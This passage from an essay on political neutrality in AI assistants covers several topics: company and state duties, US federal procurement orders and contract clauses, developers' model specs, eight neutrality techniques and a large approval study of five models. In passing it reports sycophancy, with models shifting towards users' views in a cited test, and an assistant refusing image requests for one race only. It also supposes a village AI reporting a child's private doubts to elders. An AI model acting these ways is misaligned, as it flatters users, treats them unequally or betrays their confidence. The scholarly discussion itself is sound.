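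Some dissenters want to stay. A woman may love the village and its day of rest but think women should be allowed to lead the prayers. Telling her she can leave is a poor answer, since she would have to give up a life she loves to escape the one rule she wants to change. MacIntyre's own account of tradition gives her some support. He holds that a tradition is partly an argument, so it needs members who argue. An AI that perfectly enforced the present rules could end that argument, and the rules would then lose part of what made them a tradition.

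Children are in a weaker position, since they never chose the village and may not know that anything else exists. Nozick recognised that they raise a problem for his framework. A village AI could make the problem much worse, because it might be a child's teacher, her only source of news and the first one she tells about her doubts, which it might report to the elders. Taylor's argument about choice also applies here, because the framework assumes people who can compare ways of life and choose among them but does not require any community to raise such people.

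For members to be truly free to leave, every community's AI would have to follow a few rules that the community could not change. It would have to tell a member truthfully that she may leave, carry her messages to people outside, and keep her questions private. Most religious communities could tolerate these modest rules, but elders who believe that those who leave are damned would see them as an order to keep a machine in the village that will help their children leave.

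## How near current AI systems come to neutrality

The town's AI and the village's are hypothetical. Most people who use AI talk to a general assistant owned by a private company, but philosophers developed nearly all the arguments about neutrality with states in mind. So before asking how neutral these assistants are, we should ask whether the companies have any duty to make them neutral.

### Whether companies owe neutrality

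A state can force people to obey it, and it acts in the name of all its citizens. If a town spends public money on promoting trade, a worshipper must help pay, and she can complain that the town is using her share of its power against her. She can't make that complaint about a company. A Catholic publisher wrongs nobody by printing only Catholic books, and a company that sold an openly Catholic assistant would wrong nobody either, since anyone who disliked it could use another one.

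In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues nevertheless apply the principles behind neutrality to private developers as well as states. They also note that US companies have free-speech rights, and that the Supreme Court has treated their content moderation decisions as protected speech. A law requiring every assistant to be neutral might therefore be unconstitutional. But this limits only what the government may require. Readers can still object to a newspaper's slanted report of a trial, even though the newspaper has a legal right to print it.

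The freedom to leave also matters less than it seems to. Tests suggest that most assistants lean the same way, so someone who gives up one will probably end up with another that shares its bias. People also can't leave over a bias they haven't noticed, and an assistant that offers help with anything doesn't make its leanings as obvious as a Catholic publisher does. Even a worshipper who uses no assistant lives among people whom assistants may influence.

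Companies therefore seem to owe something, though less than states do. A company that offers its assistant to everybody as a fair source of information owes them neutrality of treatment, because it has led them to expect it. A company with an openly partisan assistant owes its users honesty about that. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, reach a similar position by considering what the public needs. They consider it an essential public good that some widely used and trusted models are neutral, but they don't claim that every AI should be. This would be a duty of the industry as a whole, and it is unclear which company would have to act if none did.

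When a government uses a company's assistant, the state's duty to be neutral covers the assistant too. A woman who applies for her pension through an official chatbot cannot apply to a different government instead, and her taxes helped pay for the chatbot.

### What the US government demands

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace, but tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan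 or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

The ban on intentional bias is close to neutrality of aim, but it wouldn't cover a model that accidentally picked up a bias from its training text. The exception for judgments that users can find out about even lets a developer build a partisan model on purpose, as long as the developer discloses it. Such disclosure is honest and valuable, but it doesn't make the model neutral in any of the four senses.

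In one of the order's examples, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images about people of other races, which is a clear failure of neutrality of treatment. The order does not require models to affect rival outlooks equally, which is sensible given how hard that would be to check.

It is less clear whether the order is neutral in justification. DEI is a political programme rather than a conception of the good, so Patten's definition applies only by analogy. The order's main reason, that agencies need accurate answers, favours no outlook. But the order also calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and counts the use of concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. A historian who thinks systemic racism explains something about American cities would say that the government had taken a side in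 a dispute among historians. A defender could reply that DEI is only an example and that the rule covers every dogma. In that case the example is unnecessary, and the later official guidance restated the principle without it.

That guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. It requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and to give their staff a way to report answers that violate them. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model was made. Agencies can also ask for the standing instructions given to the model or the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors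 evaluate themselves.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, spent most of 2026 drafting a standard clause for AI contracts. Its March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems were unbiased. The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft dropped that qualification, so contractors would have had to ensure that their systems were unbiased. Civil-liberties groups including EPIC (2026) called the requirements ill-defined and asked the GSA to remove them.

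Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause in effect since 19 October no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments, and asks only for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. But the government keeps the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. A rule against unsolicited opinions is a reasonable form of what Patten calls privatization, since an official chatbot should not comment on a pensioner's religion. How neutral the tests are will depend on what the officials who write them count as ideological.

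The Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance mandatory and gives buyers template contract language that they can adapt to the risks of each purchase.

### What developers promise

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour in its Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of an early 2025 version, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, meaning defaults that a user can change. If a worshipper asks for the best case for a quiet square, the model should write it, and it should write the trader's case for a market with equal care. This is neutrality of treatment, though it allows the model to write partisan arguments when a user requests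 them.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company has such rules because it wants people to be able to understand AI and help shape it, and does not want a few people to control it. Its models follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's instructions outrank those of businesses that build on the models, and the businesses' instructions outrank those of users. OpenAI presents this partly as a way to avoid settling moral questions itself, much as Russell denied putting values into his machine. The same qualification applies here. The chain of command leaves many questions to users, but OpenAI decides which ones, because its own rules are at the top.

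Some of those rules rest on values that not everyone shares. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, commits the company not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". Like Patten's appeal to self-determination, this commitment rests on a view of persons and doesn't rank one way of life above another. But an abbot who wanted an assistant to stop his novices from reconsidering their vows might find that the rule prohibited this.

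Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. It has also used standing instructions to avoid subjective political questions. Fisher and colleagues cite these instructions as one way to make a model refuse. Such refusals are neutral in treatment only if the models refuse equally across political sides, which nobody can tell from a single answer.

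### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI can achieve it. Every answer to a political question expresses a position, even if a moderate one, and saying nothing helps whichever side is stronger. Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance. We also can't be certain of an answer's effects or of the intentions behind it. Developers train models on text and ratings from people who have biases. And because models generate text partly at random, a model that was neutral on average would still give some slanted answers.

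Most of these points support only a weaker claim than the conclusion. A moderate holds a political position, but an assistant can describe three positions without adopting the middle one. Our inability to check someone's intentions doesn't show that those intentions were partisan. Neutrality does depend on tolerance, but this shows only that its basis isn't neutral, which Patten and Waldron accept. The points about training and randomness are stronger because they give a reason to expect some unequal treatment from any model people know how to build.

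Fisher and colleagues recommend approximating neutrality because, as Raz held, it comes in degrees, and they describe eight techniques for doing so. Their recommendation doesn't depend on the claim that neutrality is impossible.

| Technique | What happens | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Usefulness; people may also miss things they need to know, such as their rights |
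| Avoidance | It explains who makes the rules for public squares | Clarity; mentioning the present rule may look like approving of it |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Brevity; weak views may look as good as strong ones |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | Fairness; the slant can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives the same answer whoever asks | Personal help; everyone may get the same biased answer |
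| Reflective neutrality | It gives worshippers a worshipper's answer and traders a trader's | Exposure to other views |
| System transparency | Its developer publishes its known leanings | Fairness, as with output transparency |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different companies' assistants give different answers | Clarity and safety; some assistants may spread falsehoods |

The first four concern a single answer, the next three a whole system, and the last all the systems that people can use. No assistant can follow all of them at once. In particular, uniform and reflective neutrality are opposites. If $M(x \mid K)$ is the system's answer to question $x$ when it has information $K$ about the user, uniform neutrality requires

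$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

for any other information $L$. Reflective neutrality requires the answers to differ whenever the users' views do. Both could claim to take no side, one because it ignores who is asking and the other because it agrees with everybody.

Reflective neutrality, the closest of the eight to a preference-serving design, has a serious defect. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a model that agrees with each user looks pluralistic only to someone who examines all its conversations together. The worshipper and the trader never hear each other's case. They ran a small test on disputed questions of value, with 198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o. Both models tended to move towards the user's view and scored poorly on whether they changed position for a reason or just because the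 user insisted. The training method is part of the cause, since people who compare answers often prefer one that agrees with them.

The transparency techniques help people allow for a model's bias, but they don't make the model neutral. The order on federal AI takes this approach when it accepts disclosure. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions, with different labels for different countries. They admit that people who know about a model's bias can still be swayed by it.

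The freedom to leave an AI assistant would be more useful if assistants had diverse outlooks, because a person who disliked one assistant's outlook could switch to another. This requires assistants that differ and users who know how they differ. Neither condition held when Fisher and colleagues wrote, since most models leaned liberal and few developers published anything about their models' leanings.

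They also tested which of the first four techniques models were using. They gave several kinds of political question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and chose in advance how a model should handle each kind. On questions of political opinion, they usually wanted the model to present several views, which GPT-4o did 99 per cent of the time. Llama took a side without saying so in 8 per cent of its answers, and R1 in 21 per cent. GPT-4o refused all 30 harmful political requests, whereas Llama answered 30 per cent and R1 answered 83 per cent.

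Much newer models have replaced all four, and the measurements were rough. GPT-4o itself sorted the answers into categories, and when two people checked a small sample, agreement was 75 per cent. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude presented several views 69 per cent of the time and avoided the question another 17 per cent. It lost marks for being more neutral than the researchers thought right. They may have been right, but they had decided, as a political liberal would, which disagreements an assistant should treat as reasonable.

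### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues leave more of the judgment to the people who disagree. In their view, neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, so an answer is neutral if both sides approve of it equally and as much as possible. Let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the approval that two sides give answer $y$ to question $x$. The *Pareto frontier* $\mathcal{P}(x)$ contains every answer that nobody could change to please one side more without pleasing the other less. The answer with *maximum equal approval* is the one on the frontier with the smallest imbalance:

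$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left|s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)\right|$$

The frontier matters because a refusal might annoy both sides equally. If a refusal scores 0.4 with each side and another answer scores 0.7 with each, both are balanced, but the refusal isn't on the frontier because the other answer scores higher with both sides.

To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 disputed US issues, including abortion, gun control, school vouchers and the death penalty. They collected 10 questions on each issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. Five models answered every question in their usual way: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Meta's Llama Maverick and xAI's non-reasoning Grok 4.1. For each question, GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced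 answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about reasonable disagreement. There were 1,600 answers in total.

The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their own position on four issues. They then read one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it, and rated how far they agreed with seven statements about it, such as "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings, but only about 19 people read each answer, so the averages across issues are much more reliable than the scores of particular answers. A score of 0 means strong disagreement with the statement about approval, 0.5 means neither agreement nor disagreement, and 1 means strong agreement.

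| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Share of issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
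| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Conservatives and liberals rated the balanced answers almost equally, with an average gap of 0.01. Each side rated them about 8 per cent lower than answers that argued its own case, with 0.68 against 0.74 for conservatives and 0.69 against 0.75 for liberals. Ratings of whether an answer was fair fell by 2 per cent or less. So people who disagree about a policy can largely agree about what a good answer looks like, and a company could offer balance without losing many partisan users. Still, 0.68 is a little short of plain agreement, and the drop was larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when the answer included the other side.

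Every model except Grok leaned liberal by default, and GPT had the widest gap, at 0.12. Grok's average gap was tiny because its leanings on different issues cancelled out. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion and affirmative action, while conservatives preferred its answers on deportation and transgender athletes. An opposite lean on deportation does little to reassure someone who cares about abortion. Grok's answers also reached the frontier on only 5 per cent of issues, so some other answer nearly always did better with one side without doing worse with the other. A small average gap is therefore poor evidence of neutrality by itself.

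Maximum equal approval is formally neutral between the two sides, because swapping them leaves the formula unchanged. It gives each side equal weight regardless of how many people are on it. If the town's 50 trading households and 30 worshipping households were the two sides, the worshippers as a group would count as much as the traders, unlike in a sum of utilities. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities. They acknowledge the objection that treating unequally powerful groups equally can preserve injustice, and reply that people usually disagree about which side has the power.

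A more awkward problem is that one side may be harder to please. Suppose an answer gives a share $t$ of its space to side 1's arguments, and the two sides' approval ratings are $s_1 = 0.5 + 0.25t$ and $s_2 = 0.75 - 0.25t$. Approval is equal at $t = 0.5$. If side 1 distrusts AI and therefore rates every answer 0.1 lower, approval is equal at $t = 0.7$, so side 1 gets 70 per cent of the space. The difference between equal approval and equal treatment hardly mattered in the study, because answers with equal space received nearly equal approval. But if companies trained models to achieve equal approval, a group could gain by becoming harder to please.

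### What the tests leave out

Developers also test their own models. OpenAI's test, like the study by Stray and colleagues, uses questions that vary in political direction and in how charged they are. The two differ mainly in who judges the answers. Stray and colleagues object that the tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't use human ratings, measure only a slant towards US liberals or conservatives, and don't rigorously define words like "balance". They also found that a single political axis is a poor guide to some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty.

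GPT 5.4 had the largest lean in the study even though OpenAI tests for political bias. The company's test may still be sound, since an answer can meet one definition of even-handedness but fail another by pleasing liberals more. But the finding suggests that agencies shouldn't rely on a vendor's own test results, which is Hickok's complaint about the federal guidance.

Even approval from thousands of people doesn't show how an answer affects anyone's opinions, and people can approve of a false answer. Stray and colleagues expect each side to catch the other's misleading arguments, but they leave this for later research. Averages can also hide flattery. If a model agreed with the view implied by every charged question, it would please conservatives in some answers and liberals in others, and the gaps in approval between them could cancel out.

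The researchers also chose the issues and gave each one two sides. One participant objected to this framing of school vouchers, writing that "There are not two sides of this coin". Stray and colleagues suggest identifying the sides from survey data instead, with a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population, where $k$ is the number of sides and somebody still has to choose it. With three sides, a group in the town would need 34 of the 100 households, so only the traders would be guaranteed representation. With five sides, a group would need only 20 households, so the worshippers and the festival households would be guaranteed representation too.

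All 20 issues are also questions of public policy. A few touch on people's deepest convictions, and some participants complained that answers applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems. But conceptions of the good matter just as much in requests that aren't political, such as when a man asks whether to accept a promotion that would take him away from his parents, or a woman asks how to spend her first free Sunday in months. An assistant could score perfectly on abortion and gun control and still advise nearly everyone to take the promotion. To detect that, researchers would have to collect ordinary requests for advice and show the answers to people with very different ways of life, including some who think a son should live near his parents.
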